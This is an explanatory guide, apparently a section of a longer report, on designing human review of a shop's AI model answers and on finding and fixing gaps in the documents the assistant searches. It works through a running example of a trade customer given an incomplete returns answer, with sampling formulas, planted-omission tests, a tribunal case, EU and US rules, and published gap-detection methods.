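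Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on company assistants, so applying these results to them is an inference. The difference between additions and omissions will probably carry over, since it appeared in edited documents, word lists and clinical notes. Detection rates will probably be different, because they differed greatly even between test notes and real notes from the same field.

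## Designing human review of the answers

The manager who knows about the 60 days cannot read every reply the assistant gives, so the shop has to decide which answers a person will review, when, and who will do it.

### Three points at which a person can step in

A person can review an answer before anyone uses it or check a sample of answers afterwards. A user who doubts an answer can also pass it to someone with more knowledge or authority. Support teams call this escalation.

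| | Before use | Sampling afterwards | Escalation by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Someone who knows the subject, such as the trade desk for trade returns | A subject expert who does not run the assistant | Someone who can decide the case, such as the duty manager |
| What they see | The question and the customer's account, then the draft answer and its passages | The logged question, answer and passages, and what the customer did next if the shop knows | The whole conversation and the user's reason for asking |
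| What they may change | The answer: they can edit, replace or withhold it | Future answers: they can report the gap and take the subject away from the assistant until someone fixes it | The outcome: they can overrule the answer and grant the refund |

Only reviewing answers before customers receive them can stop the first plumber from going home with his heater. This makes every customer wait, so it suits emailed replies better than live chat. Reviewing a sample of answers afterwards won't help him unless the shop calls him back, but it can reveal that the assistant has turned away three trade customers in a month.

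Escalation takes the least staff time because staff see only the answers that somebody doubts, but the plumber did not doubt the answer, so staff would not have seen it. Green (2021) makes a similar objection to review on request in government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, because the person harmed has to start the process. The shop can reduce this problem by automatically sending certain conversations to an employee, such as any that mention a trade account or a burning smell.

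### Choosing which answers to review

Reviewing an answer before use is worthwhile when

chance of a serious gap × cost of the gap × chance that the reviewer finds it > cost of the review

The table applies this rule to the heater question and to a routine one, using invented figures. Reviewing the heater reply takes five minutes of staff time, which costs $3, and a gap in the reply costs $200 in lost trade business.

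| Question and reviewer | Chance of a gap | Cost of the gap | Chance of finding it | Expected benefit | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a heater after 40 days, checked by someone who knows only the written policy | 5% | $200 | 5% | $0.50 | $3 |
| The same question, checked by the trade desk | 5% | $200 | 80% | $8 | $3 |
| Sunday closing time, checked by any employee | 0.5% | $10 | 90% | $0.05 | $1 |

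With these figures, reviewing the heater question covers its cost only if the reviewer finds at least 30% of the gaps, since 3 ÷ (0.05 × 200) = 0.3, so whether it is worth doing depends on who reviews it. Hiring a second person to compare replies with the policy would just double the loss.

A rare omission can also justify review if the harm is great enough. Suppose a customer writes that her heater keeps switching off, and there is a 1% chance that the reply omits a fault that could cause $20,000 of fire damage. If a technician would notice half of such omissions, each review has an expected benefit of $100.

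Checking the closing time in one customer's reply fails the test. But if 300 customers will get the same reply this month, a mistake would cost $3,000 in total, and one check would have an expected benefit of $13.50. The shop should therefore check a standard reply once, and again whenever the facts behind it change.

The rule leaves out the harm reviewers do when they change good answers. If the trade desk wrongly changed 2% of complete replies, at $50 each, that would take about $1 off the $8. A larger problem is that the shop doesn't know the chance of a gap or the chance of finding one. It can start with guesses and replace them with figures from sampling and from tests of its reviewers.

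### Listing the needed points before reading the answer

Once the shop has chosen an answer to review, the reviewer can follow this procedure:

1. Read the question and what the shop knows about the customer, but leave the AI's answer and its passages closed.
2. List the points that a good answer needs. Leave out any that would not change what the customer does.
3. Open the answer and mark each point as present, partly present or missing. Check the answer's own statements against the sources too.
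4. Ask what has changed lately, for example whether the workshop has found a new fault or a manager has agreed new terms.
5. Record any gap, its cause and the person who supplied the missing fact.

Suppose someone from the trade desk reviews the plumber's question. She sees his trade account and writes down the 30-day limit, the 60-day limit for trade customers and the refund for heaters that fail within a year. The assistant's reply mentions only the 30-day limit, so she records the missing 60-day limit as a serious gap. At day 40 he can return the heater whether it works or not, so the refund for failed heaters would matter only if he were past 60 days. If she reviewed the question the day after the technician found the dangerous thermostat, her call to the workshop in step 4 would add a warning to unplug the heater.

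To find the cause, she can look for the missing fact in the places below, in order, and stop at the first one that has it.

| Where she finds the fact | Cause to record |
|---|---|
| In the passages the model received | The model left it out when writing |
| In another indexed document or passage | Splitting or search lost it |
| In a system the assistant does not search | No connection to that system |
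| Only with a colleague, and it is new | Emergent issue |
| Only with a colleague, and it is old | Unwritten practice |

She should also note any outdated page among the passages. Whoever maintains the documents can then make the right repair.

The order of the first three steps matters because an answer can steer the person checking it. Green cites evidence that people give more weight to the factors an algorithm highlights. A reviewer who starts with a reply about 30 days will probably check the number of days and may not think about the type of customer. The most informative automatic check on clinical notes used the same order, with a model listing the important facts before they were compared with the note.

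No one seems to have tested this order with people reviewing a company assistant, and writing a list takes longer than skimming a reply. For a common subject such as returns, the trade desk could write one dated list for other staff to use. Less experienced reviewers could then check for the trade allowance even if they had never heard of it, though they would need a new list whenever the terms changed. A reviewer from another department might also think of points that the trade desk takes for granted.

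### Questions that prompt reviewers to think

A shorter alternative is to make reviewers answer a question before they can approve a reply. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. In January 2026, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues published an experiment comparing two of them among 214 people in Britain and the United States.

Each participant saw AI output for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. The output consisted of a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which was a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. The participants fell into four groups:

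- One group picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it, from a list of options or in their own words.
- Another group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group did both exercises.
- The last group just clicked a button to proceed.

All participants then wrote feedback on the output. The researchers counted it as over-reliance when a participant accepted output containing a planted error. Over-reliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that considered what-if questions.

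That was the only significant difference in over-reliance between any two groups. The experiment therefore supports choosing the assumptions question over the what-if question, but it does not show that either works better than no question.

An analysis in the paper's appendix complicates even this result by reversing the order of the two groups. After adjusting for participants' traits and the task, it puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group and 58% for the what-if group. It also shows participants doing better on tasks with planted errors, whereas the main results show them doing worse. The researchers may have reversed the coding in this analysis by mistake. Until someone repeats the experiment, the assumptions question is an unproven idea, but it is worth trying because it takes little effort.

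Interviews with another 12 people suggest how it might help. One participant had skimmed a draft and did not know how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, the participant returned to a step in the plan and noticed that it depended on information missing from the source material. Both kinds of question also led people to reopen source material they had barely looked at.

For the shop, a suitable version would be "What must be true of this customer for the reply to be right?" The reply to the plumber is right only if he is an ordinary shopper, his heater works and he has opened the box. A reviewer who checks these one by one will soon find the trade account. "What if the 30-day limit changed?" would be less useful, because it directs attention to consequences instead of missing facts. In the experiment, GPT-4o wrote the options participants chose from. The shop would do better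 to have the trade desk write them, since a model might not think of an exception that only the managers know.

Reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to which prompt to use. Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Ghosh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zana Buçinca and others in which forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but people often found the most effective methods frustrating.

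### How many answers to sample

Sampling can estimate how often answers have serious gaps, but small samples miss a lot. If a share g of all answers have a gap and the shop picks n answers at random, then

chance that the sample includes at least one gap = 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

With gaps in 2% of answers and 50 checks, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. But the reviewer also has to notice the gap. If she notices a share d of the gaps she sees, then

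chance that she finds at least one gap = 1 − (1 − g × d)ⁿ

For a reviewer who notices 30%, the chance falls to 1 − 0.994⁵⁰, or 26%. A d of 30% is realistic, given that physicians in one experiment caught about a third of flawed drafts.

| Random checks | Sample includes a gap | Reviewer who notices 30% finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 150 | 95% | 59% |
| 500 | Over 99% | 95% |

Finding no gaps in a sample of answers is weak evidence that the answers are complete. If a reviewer who notices every gap finds none in 50 answers, as many as 6% of all answers could still have gaps, at 95% confidence. For a reviewer who notices only 30% of gaps, that figure rises to 19%.

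When she does find gaps, the shop can correct for the ones she missed:

estimated share of answers with a gap = gaps found ÷ answers checked ÷ d

Three gaps in 500 answers look like a rate of 0.6%. With d at 30%, the estimate is 2%.

These formulas assume that the reviewer has a separate 30% chance of noticing each gap. But someone who has never heard of an unwritten practice, such as the trade allowance, will miss it every time, while someone who knows it may catch it every time. Suppose one unwritten rule causes all the gaps, and 30% of possible reviewers know it and always notice when it is missing. If the shop picks one reviewer at random for all 50 checks, the chance of finding a gap is 0.3 × 64%, or 19%. More checks by the same person could never raise it above 30%. Dividing the sample among people from different departments would help more.

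The shop can also check more answers on subjects where it expects gaps. If a fifth of all questions are about returns and every gap is in those answers, 10% of the returns answers have a gap. A reviewer who notices 30% of gaps would then have a 78% chance of finding one in 50 checks on returns alone, compared with 26% in 50 checks across all subjects. The shop should still draw part of the sample at random from all answers, because checking only the suspected subjects would miss gaps elsewhere. It should estimate the overall rate of gaps from the random part only.

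### Testing reviewers with planted omissions

The shop can measure d by testing the reviewer on answers with known omissions. An expert takes answers she knows are complete, removes from each one a fact that would change what the customer does, and edits the text so that nothing looks missing. She mixes these answers with intact ones in the queue of past answers, where no customer can receive them. Then she counts how many altered answers and how many intact answers the reviewer flags.

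Ghosh and colleagues prepared their planted errors in much the same way. They told GPT-4o which type of error to put in each plan, checked the results by hand, and made sure that the draft followed the faulty plan, so that nobody could find the error just by noticing that the two disagreed. The shop needs to take the same care, because reviewers would too easily spot the omission in a reply that mentions "two exceptions" but gives only one.

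The test should cover facts from different places, and the shop should report each kind separately:

| Fact removed | What a reviewer needs in order to notice |
|---|---|
| Store credit for unopened boxes | To read the rest of the cited passage |
| Refund for a heater that fails within a year | To know about another document |
| Sixty days for trade customers | To know the managers' practice |
| Last week's thermostat warning | To keep up with the workshop |

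An average catch rate of 50% could mean that a reviewer catches every omission of information in the documents and none of information that only people know. Small tests are also imprecise. If she catches 6 of 20 planted omissions, her true rate could be between about 15% and 52%.

The test will probably overstate how well reviewers catch omissions. Reviewers who see many planted omissions in one afternoon learn to expect them, so the shop should spread them over several weeks. A more basic limit is that the expert can remove only facts she knows. If nobody who prepares the test has heard of an exception at one branch, the test cannot measure whether reviewers would miss it.

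Planted tests can still provide evidence of whether reviewers catch gaps, which most checks on a review process lack. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests do not easily fit a requirement for effective human oversight. An auditor can confirm from records that a reviewer has taken a course and approved 400 answers, but not whether she would have caught a gap in any of them.

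### Whether customers have to do the checking

A company might prefer to link each answer to the official policy and leave the checking to its customers. Air Canada tried this defence before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, a bereaved customer, to claim the discount after travelling. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page on the same website, which stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Opening the link could have exposed the mistake.

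Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information on its website. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot. It held the airline responsible for everything on its site, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's reply.

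Escalation also failed in this case. In February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the reply. An employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still did not get the refund.

The decision is well known but narrow. Business Law Today notes that it came from a tribunal, not a court, and Air Canada did not supply the contract terms it relied on, so a company with stronger arguments might do better. The airline also did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. According to the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI.

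Moffatt's case also concerned a false statement. The tribunal applied the law of negligent misrepresentation, which covers statements that are "untrue, inaccurate, or misleading". The plumber could argue that a true reply misled him by leaving out the trade allowance, but *Moffatt* does not settle whether he would win. Either way, the shop should not count a link to its returns policy as review.

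### What EU law and US guidance ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of uses that can make a system high-risk. AI in some products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. An assistant that answers questions about heater returns probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that helps a company choose between job applicants could.

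The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, sets out what the people who oversee such a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
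- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Providers have to design their systems to make this possible. They can build measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it to take. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

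These duties have not started yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

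The same regulation softened a duty that does apply to an ordinary shop in the EU. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

Article 14 does not mention missing information, so an organisation that wants to catch omissions has to add that aim itself. Otherwise, a reviewer could understand the system, know about automation bias and have the power to overrule any reply, and still approve the reply to the plumber because she had never heard of the 60 days.

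The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on AI risk. The generative AI edition of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and suggests that organisations may wish to divide their resources on that basis. The rule for choosing answers to review uses the same two quantities and adds the chance that the reviewer finds the problem. Without that factor, the shop might send its riskiest answers to someone who cannot improve them.

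NIST lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens. One includes over-reliance and automation bias, and another is false content that a system presents confidently. The list has no separate entry for answers that are true but incomplete.

### The case against relying on human review

Green makes the strongest argument against relying on human review. He examined about 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that they assume, without testing it, that people can do this. The evidence he reviews suggests that people cannot do it reliably. The policies can then make things worse by creating a false sense of security and helping governments justify flawed systems. When something goes wrong, frontline staff get the blame instead of the agency that chose the system or the company that sold it.

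Later work extends the argument. The Tech Policy Press commentary *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* warns that companies can set up a review department instead of seriously reconsidering a risky technology, which shifts the burden to reviewers with little power. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers, because this does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting where people use it cause over-reliance.

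This could easily happen at the shop. Suppose a manager gives one employee six hours a day to approve 400 replies, which leaves her 54 seconds for each. She approves the reply to the plumber, he complains, and the manager points to her name on the record. At five minutes per review, she could have handled only 72 replies in that time.

One could reply to Green that imperfect review can still be worth its cost. With the invented figures for the heater question, a reviewer who finds half the gaps would bring a $5 benefit for $3 of work. This is a good answer to the claim that oversight is useless, but it does not address the false sense of security. If the shop lets the assistant answer questions about electrical faults only because a person reviews the replies, and she notices 30% of the gaps, the other 70% still reach customers. Managers should decide whether they would accept that result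 before letting the assistant answer such questions.

Another reply is that reviewing retrieved answers differs from much of the oversight that Green criticises. A caseworker who sees an algorithm's risk score often has to judge whether the prediction is wrong without any decisive information that the algorithm lacks. The trade desk, however, knows about the 60 days, which are missing from the documents the assistant reads. A person with such knowledge can add something that a better model reading the same documents could not. But this supports review only by people who have the missing knowledge, and few organisations check whether a reviewer has it before appointing them.

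Green would still allow human oversight, but he would require agencies to justify their use of an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then obtain democratic approval after public review. A shop can't put its chatbot to a public vote, but it can gather evidence by running planted tests before launch. It can then keep the assistant away from any subject where reviewers miss too much.

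His criticism therefore applies strongly to a reviewer who quickly approves everything, and much less to a few experts who check selected answers and whose detection rate the organisation has measured. The wrong person can still be blamed in the second arrangement, so the shop can decide in advance who is responsible for which gaps. The reviewer would be responsible for points on the list she was using, and the managers for any practice they had never told her about. She would also need the right to stop reviewing when the queue leaves her less than the agreed time per answer, and to have the remaining replies held or sent out marked as unreviewed.

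## Finding and filling gaps in the document collection

When the trade desk corrects the reply to one plumber, the next plumber still reads that he has 30 days. To correct the answer for everyone, someone has to change the documents the assistant uses, how it searches them or how it writes answers, and then check that the change worked.

### From a gap to a repair

The shop should first classify the gap, because each type needs a different repair and usually a different person responsible for getting it fixed.

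| Type of gap | Example | Owner | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not written | 60 days for trade customers | The manager who sets trade terms | Write the rule down |
| Out of date | The one-year warranty page | Whoever maintains the warranty terms | Replace, remove or date the old text |
| Not retrieved | The refund for a heater that fails within a year | Whoever runs the search | Reword the passage, change the search or connect another system |
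| Not stated | Store credit for unopened boxes | Whoever runs the assistant | Change the instructions or the model |

The person responsible for writing down an unwritten rule should have the authority to decide what it is. If the trade desk writes "60 days" but the managers meant it only for large accounts, the assistant will repeat the mistake to every trade customer.

The shop can also add a second version of a passage that the search keeps missing. *With Argus Eyes* describes a 2026 method that finds names in a document that are likely to cause retrieval problems and looks up a short definition of each in a reference source such as Wikipedia. It adds the definitions to a copy of the document, which is indexed alongside the original. The shop could index a copy of its warranty text that begins "Can I return a heater that has stopped working?" so that the wording is closer to what customers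 use. Someone would have to update both versions whenever the warranty changed.

After the repair, the shop should ask the original question again, along with others that the change could affect:

| Test question | Correct answer after the repair |
|---|---|
| I have a trade account. Can I return a heater after 40 days? | Yes |
| Can my plumbing firm send back a heater we bought six weeks ago? | Yes, if the firm has a trade account |
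| I have a trade account. Can I return a working heater after 70 days? | No, the limit is 60 days |
| I have no trade account. Can I return a used, working heater after 40 days? | No, the limit is 30 days |

The shop can use the question from the customer without a trade account to check that the repair has not given everyone 60 days. It can keep these questions and rerun them whenever it changes the documents, the search or the model.

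*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that follows a similar cycle. It serves the support queue of a tool for A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. Over 43 days, the system handled 499 requests and found 92 gaps, more than 90% of them topics with no documentation. An AI agent drafted each fix in under five minutes, and a person had to approve it. Nobody measured how long the approvals took, so it is unknown whether the system saved work overall.

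To test the repairs, the agent answered 35 of the original requests again using the updated documents. A panel of LLM judges, which were not told which answer was new, preferred the new one in 25 cases (71%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from 55% to 84%. One author compared the same pairs, also without knowing which answer was new, and preferred the new one about as often.

The retest used only the original requests, so it does not show whether the repairs helped with related questions. It also left out every case where the agent had been highly confident in its first answer, and the reply to the plumber could easily have been one of those cases. The system's records list all 92 gaps as fixed, but only 7 have a change in the documentation history labelled with the gap it repaired. The shop would do better to mark a gap as fixed only after the test questions pass.

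### Learning from failed questions and staff replies

The easiest place to look for gaps is the assistant's log. The shop can list the questions where the assistant declined to answer, the customer complained or the conversation went to an employee, then group them by subject. If 15 people asked about spare parts last month and the assistant declined every time, the shop probably needs a page about them.

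A log of failures will not contain the plumber's question, because the assistant answered it confidently and he went home. It also cannot contain questions nobody thought to ask. The owner of the faulty thermostat asked only about a refund, so the log would contain no question about safety.

Amazon's system partly solves this problem by comparing answers. One agent answers a support request using only the documentation, and another compares that answer with the one an engineer gave. In one case, a user asked why a long-running analysis had disappeared. The agent suggested that an automated process had replaced it or that the default view was hiding it. The engineer knew that maintenance had restarted the computer partway through and that restarted jobs have a time limit, which no document mentioned. Although the agent's answer sounded reasonable, comparing it with the engineer's revealed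 the gap.

At least 62 of the 92 gaps were found through past or incoming support requests. Another agent, which invents questions on subjects nobody has asked about, found 6. The records give no source for 21.

This method depends on someone giving a better answer than the assistant's. If the shop's assistant replies to the plumber and no employee sees the conversation, there is no second answer to compare. An employee who has never heard of the 60 days will agree with the assistant, and the system will record that the documents are sufficient. The shop could reduce the problem by sending the trade desk some ordinary questions, including ones the assistant seemed to answer well, without showing the desk the assistant's replies.

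Even a comparison may not reveal what confused a reader. In another of Masoero's cases, a user asked whether a technical document was out of date. The agent correctly explained how the document related to two newer ones and recorded that there was no gap. It recorded a gap only after the user pointed out that a note linking the three would save others the same search.

### Comparing what people ask with what the collection holds

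An organisation can also look for subjects that people often ask about but its documents rarely cover. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for mindline.sg, Singapore's national mental health website, in a study also titled *Mind the Gap*. They compared the site's 387 documents with 1,223 posts from a forum where people ask therapists questions, using about four fifths of the posts to find gaps and the rest for testing.

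A language model assigned each document and post to one of 368 narrow topics, such as "Parental conflict and household tension". The researchers then gave each topic a score:

coverage gap = [ln(1 + q) ÷ ln(1 + q_max)] × [ln((D + 1) ÷ (d + 1))]^1.5

Here q is the number of questions on the topic, q_max is the number on the most popular topic, D is the number of documents in the collection, and d is the number of those documents that cover the topic. The score rises as people ask more questions about the topic and falls as more documents cover it.

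Suppose the shop has 99 documents. Customers asked 100 questions about opening hours, the most popular topic, and 9 documents cover it. They asked 20 questions about trade accounts, and no documents cover that topic. Opening hours score 1 × (ln 10)^1.5, or about 3.5. Trade accounts score 0.66 × (ln 100)^1.5, or about 6.5, so the shop should write about trade accounts first.

Because a topic can have many unhelpful documents, the researchers also had a language model rate how useful the existing ones were, and gave the two measures equal weight. They then compared adding articles on the topics with the largest gaps to adding articles at random. With the best of four search methods, it took 162 targeted articles or 898 random ones to bring the usefulness of the search results to about 95% of the level reached with a collection of 8,027 documents. With the simplest search method, it took 1,230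 targeted articles or 2,954 random ones.

Targeting probably helped, but the comparison exaggerates how much. Within each topic, the researchers added the articles that the language model had rated most useful, but they did not select articles for the random collections this way. The same model then scored the results using the same criteria, so some of the advantage may come from choosing articles the model rated highly rather than from finding gaps. AI wrote nearly all the added articles, and no clinician reviewed them.

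The people asking questions may not represent everyone the collection serves, either. The forum's users were mostly young, while the website also serves adults who may need help with parenting, money or grief. Rare subjects can matter too, but the score will put a burning smell low on the list if only one customer asks about it.

The method's main weakness in the plumber's case is that it counts documents by topic. If the model classifies his question under "returns", the shop will appear to have plenty of documents on the subject, and the count won't show that none of them mentions the 60 days. Narrower topics would help only if someone thought to create one for trade returns.

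### Measuring which documents the test questions reach

Many organisations test an assistant with a fixed list of questions. If a shop's list has no questions about warranties, a perfect score doesn't show whether the assistant answers warranty questions correctly. *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems* (Broestl, Struever and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how well such a list covers the document collection.

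Their software turns passages and test questions into vectors and finds the question closest to each passage. The distance between them is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Then

test coverage = 1 − average distance from each passage to its nearest question

If three passages have distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.3 and the coverage is 70%. The software also groups similar passages, so a developer can see which subjects are far from any question.

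The researchers tried this on the documentation for a real product, which had 415 passages and 31 test questions. Coverage was 69.4%, and four of the five groups of passages had blind spots. A language model then wrote new questions on the neglected subjects, which raised coverage to 77.6%. Some rise was almost certain, because the new questions came from the themes of the uncovered passages. The researchers do not report how many wrong answers the new questions exposed, which would have been a more useful result.

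The percentages are useful only for comparing one list of questions with another. A score of 100% would require questions that match the passages almost exactly, and customers do not phrase their questions in the wording of a returns policy.

A high score also doesn't show whether the collection is missing documents. The shop could write a question for every passage in its index without ever asking about trade returns. The method can also remove evidence of a missing document, because it excludes questions that seem unrelated to the collection from the calculation. If several real customers ask whether the shop repairs boilers and no passage mentions boilers, the software may treat those questions as irrelevant. It flags them for a person to review, and the shop should check whether each one is off-topic or shows that a page is missing.

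### Asking follow-up questions automatically

A search may miss a document even when the collection holds it and the test questions cover its subject. Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, describe a method that JPMorgan Chase uses to look for such documents. It starts from a question that the assistant has already answered:

1. A language model lists the topics covered by the answer and the retrieved documents.
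2. It writes five follow-up questions about relevant topics that seem to be missing. Each must include a name, number or date from the original question or answer, which keeps it on the subject.
3. The assistant's usual search looks for documents that match these questions.
4. An LLM judge decides whether each new document adds a topic, repeats a known one, contradicts the answer or is irrelevant.
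5. The process repeats until it finds nothing new, for up to three rounds.

On one set of questions that each needed several documents, Re:CAP found 90% of the relevant documents after looking at an average of 238 per question. A single search that returned 500 documents found 77%. Searching with different questions therefore worked better than reading further down one list of results.

Three people examined 123 documents that Re:CAP had found but that three ordinary searches, each returning 500 results, had all missed. They judged by majority vote that 78.9% of these documents added relevant information to the original answer. On two of the bank's live systems, the figure was 73.9% of 180 documents.

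However, a document can easily add information to an answer without changing what the reader does. Re:CAP found at least one missing topic for nearly every question on the two live systems, so an organisation cannot use its list to identify which answers are seriously incomplete. Someone still has to decide which of the missing facts a reader needed. The method also discards documents that the judge marks as contradictory, and a reviewer would probably want to see those first.

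Auditing one question takes 250 to 500 calls to a language model. This cost $0.59 to $2.05 per question on public test sets and an average of $2.73 on one of the live systems, so the researchers recommend auditing a sample of questions periodically, for example before changing the search.

Re:CAP could help the customer whose heater stopped working, because a follow-up question about broken heaters might find the warranty document. Another follow-up question might cover trade accounts, but the search would return nothing about the 60 days. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds gaps in retrieval, not gaps in the collection.

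### Removing documents on purpose

The shop can also remove a document from the collection and watch what the assistant does. This can show how much harm a missing document would do, but it will not reveal which documents are already missing.

Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, tested this with manuals from Fincantieri, an Italian shipbuilder. They chose 25 faults, such as a pump that will not start, and asked three models about each in four ways. The questions used either the manual's exact terms or vaguer ones, and either named the right manual or did not. They then removed the repair procedures but left the descriptions of the faults, and asked again. They graded the answers by hand, and the table shows the share that the best model got wrong.

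| Question | Full manuals | Procedure removed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact terms, manual named | 8% | 52% |
| Vague terms, manual named | 36% | 52% |
| Exact terms, manual not named | 36% | 68% |
| Vague terms, manual not named | 56% | 72% |

When the procedure was missing, the assistant often adapted one for a similar fault, combined several or gave general advice. Even so, 36% of answers to the most precise questions contained every necessary step. But an engineer would have had trouble telling a good adaptation from a bad one.

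The loss looked much smaller on an automatic measure. When the researchers removed the procedures, the similarity between the answers and the expected text fell by only 9.7% on average across the models. An organisation that runs this kind of test should therefore have someone read the answers.

The models had 3 to 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on the company's own computers, and a current commercial model might do much better. Each figure in the table comes from only 25 questions. The test is still easy to repeat with another model. The shop could copy its index, remove the warranty document from the copy and ask the assistant 20 questions about broken heaters. If the assistant sends customers to an employee, a real gap on that subject would do limited harm. If it answers from the returns policy, the shop should check its documents on that subject more carefully.

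The shop can remove only documents it has, and it has no page about the 60 days. It could write a temporary page on trade terms and test the assistant with and without it. The test would show something about how the assistant handles that kind of gap, but someone would have to find the missing fact before writing the page.

### Interviewing staff with an AI agent

An organisation has to ask people about knowledge that nobody has written down. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent could do the interviewing. The agent had to describe a table of company data, including what each column meant.

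The researchers built simulated companies of 20, 75 or 200 employees, all played by a language model. One employee knew everything about the table, and pieces of that knowledge had spread to others the way a disease spreads. The agent started with a junior employee. After each exchange, it updated its description, scored it, listed what was missing, and decided whether to continue or speak to someone else. If an employee recommended a colleague, the agent went to that person next.

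The agent achieved full recall in 820 of 864 simulations (94.9%). Full recall meant only that the final description mentioned every column, and the agent had the column names from the start, so the figure does not mean that it recovered 95% of what the employees knew. Rated by an LLM judge, its explanations of the columns averaged 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original and 2.65 for coherence.

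More encouragingly, the agent often managed without the employee who knew everything. In companies of 200 people, it reached that person in only 14% of simulations, but it scored its own descriptions only slightly lower than in smaller companies. It made an average of 36 contacts in these companies, including repeat contacts with the same person. If each took ten minutes with a real employee, one table would take six hours of staff time.

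Real staff would also be harder to interview than the simulated employees, who each had a written description of what they knew and which colleagues might know more. A real shop manager may not realise that the 60 days are worth mentioning, or may not want to admit to ignoring the policy. The researchers have started using the agent with real employees at Kunumi, where they work, but report only that early results suggest better documentation.

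Interviews are still the most direct way to find the plumber's missing fact, whether a person or an agent conducts them. A manager can answer "When did you last accept a return after 30 days, and why?" more easily than "Is anything missing from the returns policy?", because remembering an event is easier than thinking of a gap unaided. The shop could find good examples to ask about in its sales records. Interviews can't reveal a fact that none of the staff knows, such as a fault that customers have noticed but not reported.

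### Estimating how many gaps remain

The shop can get a rough estimate of how many gaps it has missed by having two reviewers search separately and checking how much their lists overlap. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose Ana finds 20 gaps and Ben finds 15, and 10 of them appear on both lists. Ben found 10 of Ana's 20, so he seems to find about half of all gaps. If his 15 are half the total, there are 30:

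estimated total = Ana's gaps × Ben's gaps ÷ gaps found by both = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different gaps, so about 5 remain unseen. The estimate is imprecise with numbers this small. If they had 8 gaps in common instead of 10, the estimated total would be 37.5, leaving about 10 unseen.

The calculation assumes that Ben is as likely to find a gap that Ana missed as one that she found. That assumption fails if both rely on the same documents. Suppose there are 50 gaps, 30 that someone could find by reading the documents and 20 that only the managers know about. If Ana and Ben read the same documents and never speak to a manager, they could still find 20 and 15 gaps, with 10 in common, and estimate a total of 30. They would then think 5 gaps remained, but the actual number would be 25, including the 20 that neither of them could have found.

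The estimate can also be too low when both reviewers have access to everything, because some gaps are easier to notice than others. Both reviewers tend to find the obvious gaps, so their findings overlap heavily and few gaps seem to remain.

Reviewers with different knowledge find more gaps between them, but they can make the estimate too high. If Ana works on the trade desk and Ben repairs heaters, they may find only 2 of the same gaps. The formula would then give 20 × 15 ÷ 2 = 150, mostly because they were looking at different subjects. The shop could instead have two people from different branches review the same subject, both free to read the documents and question the staff. It should treat the result as an estimate of the gaps that people like them could find.

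### The costs of writing everything down

Many gaps come from missing documents, but some facts should not be in a collection that every customer can search, such as terms the shop has agreed with one building company. The methods for finding gaps can also expose private information. Support requests may contain customers' names, so Amazon's agents work inside the team's existing access controls. Joshi and colleagues warn that automatic follow-up questions must respect the permissions of the person who asked the original question, or the audit could reveal documents that person is not allowed to read.

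*Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes a system for preserving energy engineers' knowledge before they retire. It would require each expert's written consent, an agreement on who owns the recorded knowledge, and a way for the expert to have it deleted. Answers would also show where the information came from, because one engineer's habits can reflect personal bias as well as experience. Cervera has not yet tested the system.

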